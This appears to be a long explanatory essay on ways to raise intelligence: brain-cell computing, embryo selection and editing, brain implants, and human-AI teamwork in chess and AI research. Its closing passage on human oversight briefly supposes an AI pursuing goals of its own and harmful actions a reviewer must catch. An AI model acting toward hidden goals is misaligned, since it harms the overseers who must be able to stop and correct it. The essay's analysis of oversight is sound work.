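Cortical Labs sells the CL1, rents it out over the internet, and will run a customer's whole experiment. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* reported a rent of $300 a week. In March 2026 the company unveiled a small data centre in Melbourne and announced another in Singapore with the data centre operator DayOne. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the technology as "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream chips.

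The Singapore prototype, which the partners showed to guests in August, is a single rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore. It holds 16 million neurons, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), or about one for every 5,400 in a human brain. The partners' announcement (NUS Medicine, 2026) describes the rack as a way to expand AI with much less power. The Next Web points out that the announcement gives no benchmark or figure for how much work the rack does per watt.

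FinalSpark sells remote access to its organoids, not machines. The price was $500 a month in 2024 and $1,000 by mid-2025, though the company gave nine universities free access. Public money mostly reaches the field through research grants. For example, the European Union helped fund Magliaro and Ahluwalia's work, and an American government institute for neurological disease funded Qian's.

### Drug testing is a different business

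The companies promote neuron cultures for two uses with very different requirements. To compete with AI chips, cultures would have to be fast, cheap to run, reliable and available in huge numbers. In medical research, they are an alternative to other cell cultures and laboratory mice, so it does not matter that a laptop could play Pong better.

Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, told Scientific American that at least 93 per cent of clinical trials of neuropsychiatric drugs fail. He argues that testing drugs on neurons that receive no information is part of the problem, and that neurons connected to a game respond differently to drugs and show disease differently. If he is right, a culture that performs a simple task poorly is still useful, because researchers can measure whether a drug improves its performance. At the University of Exeter, Kyle Wedgwood is using FinalSpark's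 organoids to look for ways to restore memory disrupted by diseases such as Alzheimer's.

Several of the obstacles to computing with living neurons matter much less in drug testing. A drug test can finish within six months, and nobody needs to copy a trained culture. Small cultures are enough if a laboratory can run many of them. Differences between cultures still add noise, but a patient's own cells can show how a drug affects that patient, which no chip can do.

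Getting enough oxygen to organoids remains a problem in medicine. Vijakumaran and colleagues warn that a shortage changes the activity of genes involved in metabolism and DNA repair, which could distort drug test results. The shortage is also one reason most organoids stay at a stage resembling a fetal brain in mid-pregnancy, so they model disorders of early development better than diseases of old age.

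## Can people be made more intelligent, and how soon?

A living person's brain has a working blood supply, lasts for decades and can learn almost anything, so improving people avoids the obstacles that limit neurons in a dish. It also starts with a whole human being, including their values. The drawback is that the most powerful methods would be slow, because they would act on embryos, which take more than twenty years to grow into researchers.

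### Stop AI, then enhance people

The best-known plan for enhancement comes from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt the development of such AI. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, the leading answer to what should happen next is that the halt should last "long enough to develop human intelligence augmentation", brain emulation or some other way out of danger.

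In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell an exciting theory about making gold from real knowledge. Chemists had centuries to correct their mistakes, but people may get only one chance with a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people would still have ordinary human brains and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group like this might try to seize power, so they want its members to be visibly altruistic, enhanced slowly and employed by a well-designed institution.

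They reject the easier option of asking AI to solve alignment, because nobody could check its answer. Their own plan has the same problem, since ordinary people would have to decide whether to trust a solution from enhanced researchers and would be no better at judging it than they are now. In a remark quoted in another discussion of MIRI's strategy, Yudkowsky doubted that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough without enhancement, because today's institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. Another participant replied that, if so, politicians can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right either.

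In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, calls for many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so this means 105 points above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He would stop there because larger changes add risk. He repeatedly warns that his table comparing the methods contains "made-up numbers", but he is confident that genetic changes made before birth will work. He thinks brain emulation is riskier because a partial success could be a major advance in AI.

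One objection, known as Algernon's law, is that any simple genetic change that would make people cleverer is likely to have a drawback, because otherwise it would probably have evolved already. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a constraint. A reader of his essay replied that the law assumes evolution has finished, which takes a very long time. The best evidence on this point is the variation between living people, which is all that embryo selection uses.

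### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and can test a few cells from each embryo before choosing one to implant. Embryo selection for intelligence ranks the embryos by a polygenic score. To calculate it, software counts an embryo's copies of each genetic variant, multiplies each count by the variant's estimated effect and adds up the results. The estimated effects come from studies that compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults.

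Under ideal conditions, the expected gain in IQ over a randomly chosen embryo is:

gain = E(max of n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

E(max of n) is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws tends to be. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts among unrelated people. The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents differ from each other only about half as much, measured as variance, as unrelated people do. With ten embryos and a score that predicts 10 per cent of the variation:

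1.54 × 15 × √0.05 ≈ 5 IQ points

Having more embryos to choose from helps little. The median IVF cycle produces five embryos fit to test, which lowers the gain to about 4 points, and a thousand embryos would raise it only to 11. A better score helps more, but the gain grows with the square root of R², the share of variance the score explains, so doubling the gain takes a score that explains four times as much variance.

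Published estimates differ mainly in the value of R². *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gave the first prominent figures. According to Interweave Consulting (2016), a blog that discusses the paper's results, it assumed that IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos from one couple, which gave a gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten. In the formula, that gain requires a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ, and no such score exists.

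In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used a real score instead. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men, matched them at random into 500 imaginary couples and simulated ten embryos for each couple. The score predicted 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ, and the best embryo was about 3 IQ points above average.

| Estimate | R² in the formula | Expected gain from ten embryos (IQ points) |
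|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 0.50 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 0.043 | 3 |
| Herasight's score, on a short test | 0.13 | 6 |
| Herasight's score, corrected for errors in the test | 0.21 | 7 |

The last two rows are calculated from results that Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, has published for its own genetic score. They apply to people of European ancestry. The company tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had answered 13 questions on verbal and numerical reasoning. Such a short test measures ability imprecisely, which makes any genetic score look less accurate than it is. Correcting for this is reasonable because parents care about the child's ability, not one test result. But Herasight keeps its exact method secret, so nobody outside the company can check the score itself.

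Other estimates are in the same range. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that selecting from ten embryos could add at most 9 points if the scores use only common variants. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates 6 points and notes that a person who takes a test twice in a month typically gets results 8 points apart.

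Parents could not count on this gain, because it is an average, and chance and upbringing affect each child far more. With the 2019 genetic score, 95 per cent of children would fall within about 29 IQ points of the prediction. Even with a perfect genetic score, that margin would be 13 to 19 points. Karavani and colleagues also studied real families with up to 20 grown children, using height because its genetic scores are more accurate. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

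A small average gain could still matter if very many families used the method, because it would have its largest proportional effect at the extremes. About three children in 100,000 would normally have an IQ above 160. If the average rose by 7.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about 23 would. That would help science over a generation or two, but the average gain would still be far smaller than 105 points.

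### Why scores do worse between siblings and across ancestries

A polygenic score can predict IQ among strangers for reasons that don't help anyone choose an embryo. Parents provide a home as well as genes. If certain variants make parents more likely to read to their children, those variants in the parents will predict the children's test results, even for a child who didn't inherit them. Some variants are also more common in groups that have had better schools. Siblings share a home and ancestry, so comparing them shows how much of the prediction comes from the genes each one inherited. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that tests on siblings are especially important for companies whose product compares two genomes from the same family.

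In Herasight's test, the correlation between the score and the test result fell from 0.41 among unrelated people to 0.36 between siblings. Using the sibling figure lowers the formula's estimate of the gain from 6.6 points to 5.8, before any correction for the quality of the test. This drop is fairly small, and other data have shown larger ones.

Scores lose strength across ancestries for a different reason. Most variants in a score don't affect intelligence themselves but are markers that people tend to inherit along with a nearby variant that does. Which markers go with which variants depends on a population's history, so a score based on Europeans uses some markers that predict little in other populations. Among American children, Herasight's score kept 89 per cent of its strength in Hispanics, 66 per cent in African Americans and 59 per cent in East Asians. A gain of 7 points for a European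 couple would therefore be about 4 for an East Asian couple. Studies of more varied populations could close much of this gap.

RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* claims that Herasight's customers will generally also choose a child with better mental health and a more prestigious job. Sibling comparisons support a modest effect on occupation, but most of the mental health results come from comparing children in different families, the method most likely to mislead.

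Doctors remain cautious even about using scores to avoid disease, a less controversial goal. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer risk, advises against using scores routinely to choose embryos, partly because nobody has followed the resulting children for long enough.

### Repeating the selection in the laboratory

Choosing once among ten embryos uses very little of the existing genetic variation. Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice many times. A laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. Each round would take months instead of the decades that a human generation takes.

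Choosing the best of ten raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so nine rounds would raise it by about 10 if each worked as well as the first. Benson-Tilsen calculates what this would achieve with a score that has a correlation of one-third with IQ:

10 × ⅓ × 15 = 50 IQ points

He thinks a related method, which selects among dividing cells without making embryos each time, could do it in a few months for very roughly $100,000. Fifty points is a huge gain but less than half his goal. Even with Herasight's better score, reaching 105 points would require raising that score by more than 15 standard deviations.

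The arithmetic assumes that the effects of variants add up, which researchers have tested only within the ordinary human range, so nobody knows whether it holds beyond that. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* adds up all the helpful variants in the human population and gets a predicted IQ of around 1,700. That figure has no clear meaning, since IQ is defined by comparison with other people, but it shows that the formula can produce predictions far beyond any evidence.

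The more immediate obstacle is biological. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active, and the body resets these marks when it makes eggs and sperm. An embryo with the wrong marks may not develop normally. Benson-Tilsen considers getting the marks right the main bottleneck, and the problem is still unsolved for human cells. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but nobody has announced a human birth by this method. *Iterated embryo selection* reports an older forecast that the first would come in the mid-2030s. That birth would show that a single round is possible in people, but not whether a child born after nine rounds would be healthy.

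### Editing an embryo's genes

Editing would write chosen genetic variants into an embryo instead of relying on chance to produce them. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and human embryos often lose large pieces of a chromosome as a result. Base editing changes a single letter of the DNA and nicks only one strand. Zimmer (2026) reports that the cell biologist Dieter Egli and his colleagues at Columbia University tried base editing on human embryos, targeting a gene that affects cholesterol and genes for a form of haemoglobin.

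The results, posted in June 2026, are the best evidence so far. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that the edits were efficient and caused no detectable large deletions. Some embryos developed for about a week, to the stage at which doctors would normally implant them. But many embryos were mosaics, in which some cells had the edit and others didn't, and the editor sometimes changed the wrong part of the genome. Egli says in *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) that mosaicism makes outcomes "impossible to predict" and so prevents clinical use. Embryos given large amounts of the genetic instructions for some editors stopped developing. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge have also used base editing in human embryos, but only to learn what the NANOG gene does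 in early development.

Editing for intelligence would be much harder than correcting a disease gene. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, each very slightly, so a large gain would probably take hundreds of edits. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of success, 300 edits would all succeed in only about 5 per cent of embryos. Scientists would also need to know which variants cause the differences in ability. Selection can rely on markers, because an embryo that inherits a marker usually inherits the useful variant too, but adding the marker alone would have no effect.

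A laboratory could avoid mosaicism by editing stem cells, growing many copies and keeping only those without errors. It would then have to turn an edited cell into an egg, a sperm or an embryo, which again raises the unsolved problem of the chemical marks.

### Laws and companies

The only known births from edited embryos are those the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that much of the world keeps extremely strict limits on embryo editing, especially when the aim is a birth. British law forbids implanting an edited embryo, and in countries that have ratified it, the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine, forbids changes that descendants would inherit. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that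 Japan's parliament passed a law against gene-edited babies on July 17, 2026. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration is not allowed to review trials that involve embryo editing, so no such trial can legally begin. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the rules.

Most of the companies in this field say they want to prevent disease:

- Origin Genomics, in New York, is the entrepreneur Cathy Tie's second company in embryo editing. The first, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what she called "co-founder conflict", according to Undark (2026). In its launch announcement, Origin Genomics promised to work on severe inherited diseases, only in the United States and under independent ethical review. In September, Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that it was testing its technology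 on cells.
- Preventive, whose founder Lucas Harrington trained with the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, is still doing preclinical research and has looked at countries with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. Harrington estimates that editing an embryo would cost about $5,000.
- Bootstrap Bio, in California, is the exception. Cybertechmag (2025) reported that it was interested in enhancing intelligence and was looking for its first investors.

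None of the three start-ups covered in that 2025 report had significant staff or facilities. Some scientists nevertheless worry that work on disease will make enhancement possible. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the biochemist Alexis Komor said of Egli's results, "The cat's out of the bag." Editing a few genes for disease would improve the editing tools, but it wouldn't identify the hundreds of variants needed for a large gain in intelligence.

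### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Base editing already works in patients. Zimmer reports that in 2025 doctors used a customised treatment to cure a baby of a potentially lethal genetic disorder. That treatment went to the liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain. In mice, researchers have corrected single disease mutations in brain cells, but nobody has made an adult animal or person more intelligent by editing hundreds of variants.

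Delivery is one reason, since even the better viruses used in brain mapping miss most brain cells. Another is that many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic guess is that an adult could gain at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. If possible, a gain that large could take an exceptional researcher most of the way to Benson-Tilsen's target, making it far more useful to the plan than its modest size suggests.

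Drugs and brain stimulation are the fastest but weakest options. Stimulants such as caffeine help tired people stay alert, but no known drug makes a healthy, rested person much more intelligent. Weak electric currents applied through the scalp have had small and inconsistent effects in volunteers. Benson-Tilsen suggests looking for signalling molecules that would restore adults' childhood ability to learn, though he says he hasn't studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. Adults may have permanently lost some of the connections that a child's brain could use.

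### A child born in 2028 starts work around 2050

If parents choose an embryo in 2027, the child could be born in 2028 and begin research at 22, in 2050. The only method ready for her is embryo selection, which gives about 7 of the 105 IQ points that Benson-Tilsen wants. The commenter who mentioned an IQ of 1,700 guesses that stronger methods are five to eight years away, so children born using them would begin research in the mid-2050s. That guess is optimistic, since it leaves little time to find out whether the first children are healthy before making more.

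Most of the forecasts given earlier put the arrival of human-level AI built from scratch before she starts work, and OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is around the time of her birth. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview had spent several years studying enhancement, then switched to AI alignment because he didn't think there was time for even one generation.

Another reader suggested starting with smaller gains, because somewhat cleverer people would find better methods of enhancement. Someone in the discussion replied that each step is slow, because even an adult who suddenly became much more intelligent might need about ten years to master a new field, and children need a generation.

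Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement can't win a race against AI. They say enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and that the AI companies have to shut down first. Benson-Tilsen adds that delaying AI only helps "if you have an out", meaning a way for the delay to end well. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a halt but has no plan for using the time.

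But the halt would have to be extraordinarily long. If the first strongly enhanced people begin work in the mid-2050s and need ten years or more, it would have to last about 40 years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk of collapse could be no more than 1.7 per cent a year:

(1 − 0.017)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.5

At 5 per cent a year, the chance would be about 13 per cent. The risk would probably rise with time, because computers would keep getting cheaper and breaking the rules would take fewer people. Governments would have to block general AI while perhaps allowing narrow systems for biology, which Yudkowsky and Soares think could speed up enhancement. Inspectors would then have to tell the two apart for decades.

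Ordinary researchers would also have those 40 years. Enhancement is essential to the plan only if they would fail, as Yudkowsky expects, and no one can test that in advance. If they could succeed, most of the benefit would come from the halt, and enhancement would be a useful addition.

The plan also needs public support for both the halt and enhancement, which are unpopular. Surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection* found that 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of screening embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and approval rose sharply afterwards. Opinion of embryo screening could change too, though critics would still object that the children can't consent and that rich families would benefit first. Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who oppose enhancement to support the halt anyway. This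 makes a halt easier to achieve, but many of the governments that joined would have laws against editing embryos and no commitment to change them.

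## Does joining people to AI, by implant or by teamwork, give more than either alone?

Enhancing embryos takes a generation, but an adult can work with AI now. Most people who do so use a keyboard, and a few dozen people with paralysis have implants that connect their brains to a computer. The implants attract more attention, partly because Elon Musk has said they will let people keep up with AI. They can do that only if people fall behind because their connection to computers is slow.

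### How an implant reads the brain

Most of these implants record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. It often stays active after injury or disease has cut it off from the muscles. Reading an intended movement takes four steps:

1. Electrodes detect spikes from nearby neurons. Neuralink, the company Musk founded in 2016, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads of electrodes, which lead to an implant in the skull.
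2. Software counts the spikes at each electrode many times a second.
3. A decoder converts the counts into a command, such as moving a cursor to the left.
4. The user sees what happened and adjusts.

The simplest decoder is a single multiplication:

v = W × r

Here r is the list of spike rates, v is the cursor's velocity, and W is a table of weights. To find the weights, researchers ask the user to imagine moving the cursor towards set targets, then fit W so that the decoded movement points towards the target. Speech decoders use larger networks to estimate which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words.

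A decoder's weights go out of date as the brain changes and the electrodes shift. *Neural Digital Twins* (Habibi Bina, Baghernezhad and colleagues, 2026) lists frequent recalibration among the main problems of current interfaces, along with delays, surgical risk and decoders that work poorly on a new person. Neuralink is trying to reduce recalibration by using more data. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the company has collected over 50,000 hours of brain signals from its trial participants, most of which went unused for a long time because nobody had labelled them. According to a headline from the Russian technology site iXBT, a model trained on these signals makes calibration several times faster.

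### Why writing is harder

A decoder can be wrong about many individual neurons and still get the movement right, because the errors partly cancel and the user corrects the rest. Writing into the brain tolerates less error. Current from an electrode excites whatever cells and fibres are nearby, and researchers seldom know which pattern of activity would produce a given experience.

Cochlear implants work well because the inner ear arranges its nerve fibres by pitch, so engineers know roughly which fibres to stimulate for each sound. More than a million people have received one. Retinal implants have fared poorly. Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that after decades of work, every patient remained legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. Touch is more promising, since stimulating the brain to produce sensations of touch has helped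 people control a robotic arm.

Nobody has written a skill or a fact into a human brain. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that skills may be impossible to transfer directly. A pianist's brain activity has been fitted to her own fingers and muscles by years of correcting mistakes, so copying it into someone else would not enable that person to play. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

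### Implants at the end of 2026

More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials. In November 2026 the company said that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of device control and speech, and a planned study of vision. In July the company showed a participant driving a powered wheelchair by thought. In *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese business analysis, 钛媒体 treats the demonstration as evidence of feasibility but says that proper data on safety and reliability are still needed.

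Other groups are trying to avoid brain surgery. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. It announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* presents Brain2Qwerty, which turns brain signals recorded outside the head into text. The 2025 version got about a third of the characters wrong, even with a magnetic scanner far too large to wear.

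The most impressive result so far is in speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a paralysing disease, who has used his implant every day for two years without researchers present and who works full time. The implant lets him do more than he could alone. Whether a healthy person would gain anything depends on speed.

Engineers measure that speed in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English text carries only about one bit per character, because the earlier letters make the next one easy to guess. An expert typist who writes 120 words a minute therefore produces:

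2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

The table applies the same conversion to other speeds, except in the two rows about pointing.

| Method | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Average typist | 51 words a minute | 4 |
| Two implants that decode attempted speech, 2023 | 62 and 78 words a minute | 5 and 6.5 |
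| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Clear speech | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Neuralink cursor, 2026 | Not given in words | 11.32 |
| Hand movements in laboratory tests | Not given in words | 10 to 12 |

The two speech implants of 2023 got about a quarter of the words wrong, so their true rates were lower. The cursor figure comes from Neuralink by way of SecurityLab, another Russian technology site. It isn't comparable with the expert typist's figure, although it is higher, because cursor tests use random targets, which nobody can guess in advance. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts as almost 10 bits, so 11.32 bits per second means little more than one correct click a second. If the same user pointed at a keyboard with 30 keys and kept up the same bit rate, she would type about 28 words a minute, or 2.3 bits per second of English. It is fairer to compare the cursor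 figure with hand movements. The implant now matches those of healthy people, so it offers them no gain, though it is a remarkable achievement for someone who can't move.

### Would a faster link let people keep up with AI?

Musk's case for Neuralink goes well beyond medicine. In *The Merge*, Vance, who has followed the company since 2018, describes Musk's belief that humans and machines may become one. Musk wants a fast connection so that people can live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he says. "It's just too slow."

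Zheng and Meister think the fingers are innocent. They collected measurements of many human activities and found that nearly all run at around 10 bits per second, including some that need no quick movements. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning which one it is takes 65 bits. A champion needed 5.5 seconds:

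65 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second

He took about as long to solve the cube as to study it. If hands were the bottleneck, studying should have been much faster. A record-holder who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in only 4.9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant.

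Their figure has exceptions. Reading reaches 28 to 45 bits per second, and a study of 17 languages put speech at 39, though it used less context to predict each syllable. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, which would make the total vastly higher, but he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, make the same distinction between deliberate thought and the control of movement. A person needs the fast signals that control movement to feel at home in a robotic body, and the slow ones of deliberate thought to direct an AI system.

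Matt Angle runs the implant company Paradromics and has a commercial interest in fast implants, but he makes a good reply in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Similarly, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to recover 10 bits per second of intention. He adds that people value experience as well as results, and that nobody who can see would swap sight for a spoken description. These are strong reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't support Musk's argument. Angle himself remarks that, judged purely on tasks, today's implants already carry enough data for people to abandon their bodies.

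Musk's best remaining hope is that the brain contains a faster stream of thought that no natural activity reveals. Jiang concedes that the measurements can't rule this out, because they all come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles. But an implant that tapped such a stream would also pick up words the user was only considering or had decided not to say. The user would have to consciously confirm which words she meant. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought.

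If an implant worked perfectly and brought an average typist up to 10 bits per second, she would communicate about two and a half times as fast. She could already get a slightly larger gain by dictating. Getting information from AI to people is a bigger problem. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so if a group of AI agents writes 3,000 words a minute, a person needs more than 12 hours to read each hour of their work. Even if an implant delivered the words instantly, she would still have to understand them.

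This objection would not apply to a device that added to the brain's own thinking instead of carrying messages to and from it. Nobody knows how to build one, and doing so would involve all the difficulties of writing into the brain.

### When does a team beat its better half?

The best-known evidence on teamwork without implants is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. They expressed each result as the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On this scale, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

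| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than its stronger member working alone. In creative tasks such as writing, teams appeared to do better than their stronger member, but only about a tenth of the 370 measured effects came from such tasks, and the true gain could be zero.

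Two of the experiments show the pattern. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In the other, bird experts identified birds in photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time on their own, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Unlike the people reading reviews, the bird experts knew when to ignore the AI.

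Simple arithmetic explains why this gets harder as AI improves. Let q be the AI's accuracy, a the share of cases in which the person corrects one of its mistakes, and b the share in which the person overrules it when it was right:

team accuracy = q + a − b

Suppose a person catches half of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 3 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the person raises the score to 90 + 5 − 2.7 = 92.3 per cent. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the same person lowers it to 99 + 0.5 − 3 = 96.5 per cent, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly overrule.

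Later experiments with language models mostly fit this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave doctors difficult decisions about patient care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, but no better than GPT-4 by itself. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than people without them. Users left out important details when they described the case and often didn't act on a correct suggestion, and a faster connection to the model wouldn't have fixed these failures of communication.

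Human-AI teams still look more promising in creative work. In a 2025 study of 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that one person with AI developed product ideas about as good as those from two people without it. The study didn't test AI by itself, so it can't show that a person with AI does better than AI alone.

The evidence on programming has gone out of date quickly. In 2025, the evaluation group METR found that AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19 per cent slower, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. In February 2026, after repeating the experiment with newer tools, METR estimated that AI made returning developers about 18 per cent faster, with a wide margin of error. By then, some developers refused to do certain tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. These experiments used models far weaker than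 those of late 2026.

### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were better than they were. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust in which positions, and where to make the programs look deeper. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

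The advantage didn't last. In 2014 teams still won more games than unaided programs in one such tournament, but only 53 to 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly. Three years later DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself within hours to play better than any human-designed program, and programs have since become so strong that a person who changes their moves is more likely to do harm than good. The partnership was useful for fifteen to twenty years, close to the fifteen that Licklider had allowed for his own version in 1960.

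Chess may exaggerate how completely the human contribution disappears. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, and nearly every game is now drawn in top-level correspondence chess, where players can use programs and think for days. A person who understood something the program didn't would have little chance to show it. Research has no similar limit on how good a result can be, and someone has to choose the question. But these differences only delay the point at which AI alone outperforms a person working with AI. Chess was an easy place for that to happen because its rules are fixed, and AI is now improving at tasks without fixed rules.

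### How much AI research still needs people?

AI research matters most here because it determines how fast everything else changes. OpenAI's *The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, with people leading the rest.

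The companies count different things, so the figures don't show which is furthest ahead. For now, people and AI together can do research that neither could do as well alone, since agents fail at more than half of even these short tasks without help. OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, so this can change quickly.

As AI gets faster, people do a smaller share of the work but account for a larger share of the time. Imagine a project that takes ten days, of which two go on human judgement and eight on work that AI can do. If AI does its part k times as fast as a person, the project takes:

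2 + 8/k days

If the AI works at ten times human speed, the project takes 2.8 days, and the person's two days of work make up 71 per cent of that. At a hundred times human speed, the project takes 2.08 days, and the person's share rises to 96 per cent. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't take less than two days. An implant would barely help. If typing took up a tenth of the person's two days, an instant connection would save at most 0.2 days.

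The only way to go much faster is to hand some of the judgement to AI too. A company that does so could finish in hours what takes a more cautious rival two days, so competition would push companies to remove people from the process even where people still improved the results.

### Adding ability and keeping someone responsible

One reason to keep a person in a team with AI is that they make the work better. The other is that somebody should decide what the system is for, be able to stop it and answer for what it does. These reasons call for different tests, because a person who doesn't improve the work can still be essential for overseeing the system.

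The reviewer who lowered accuracy from 99 to 96.5 per cent is an example. Suppose the AI proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. She stops 50 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 297 good ones. If each good action she blocks delays work by an hour, and each harmful action takes a hundred hours to repair, she saves 5,000 hours of repair and causes 297 hours of delay. The case for keeping her is stronger if a single harmful action could be catastrophic, or if the AI might be working towards goals of its own.

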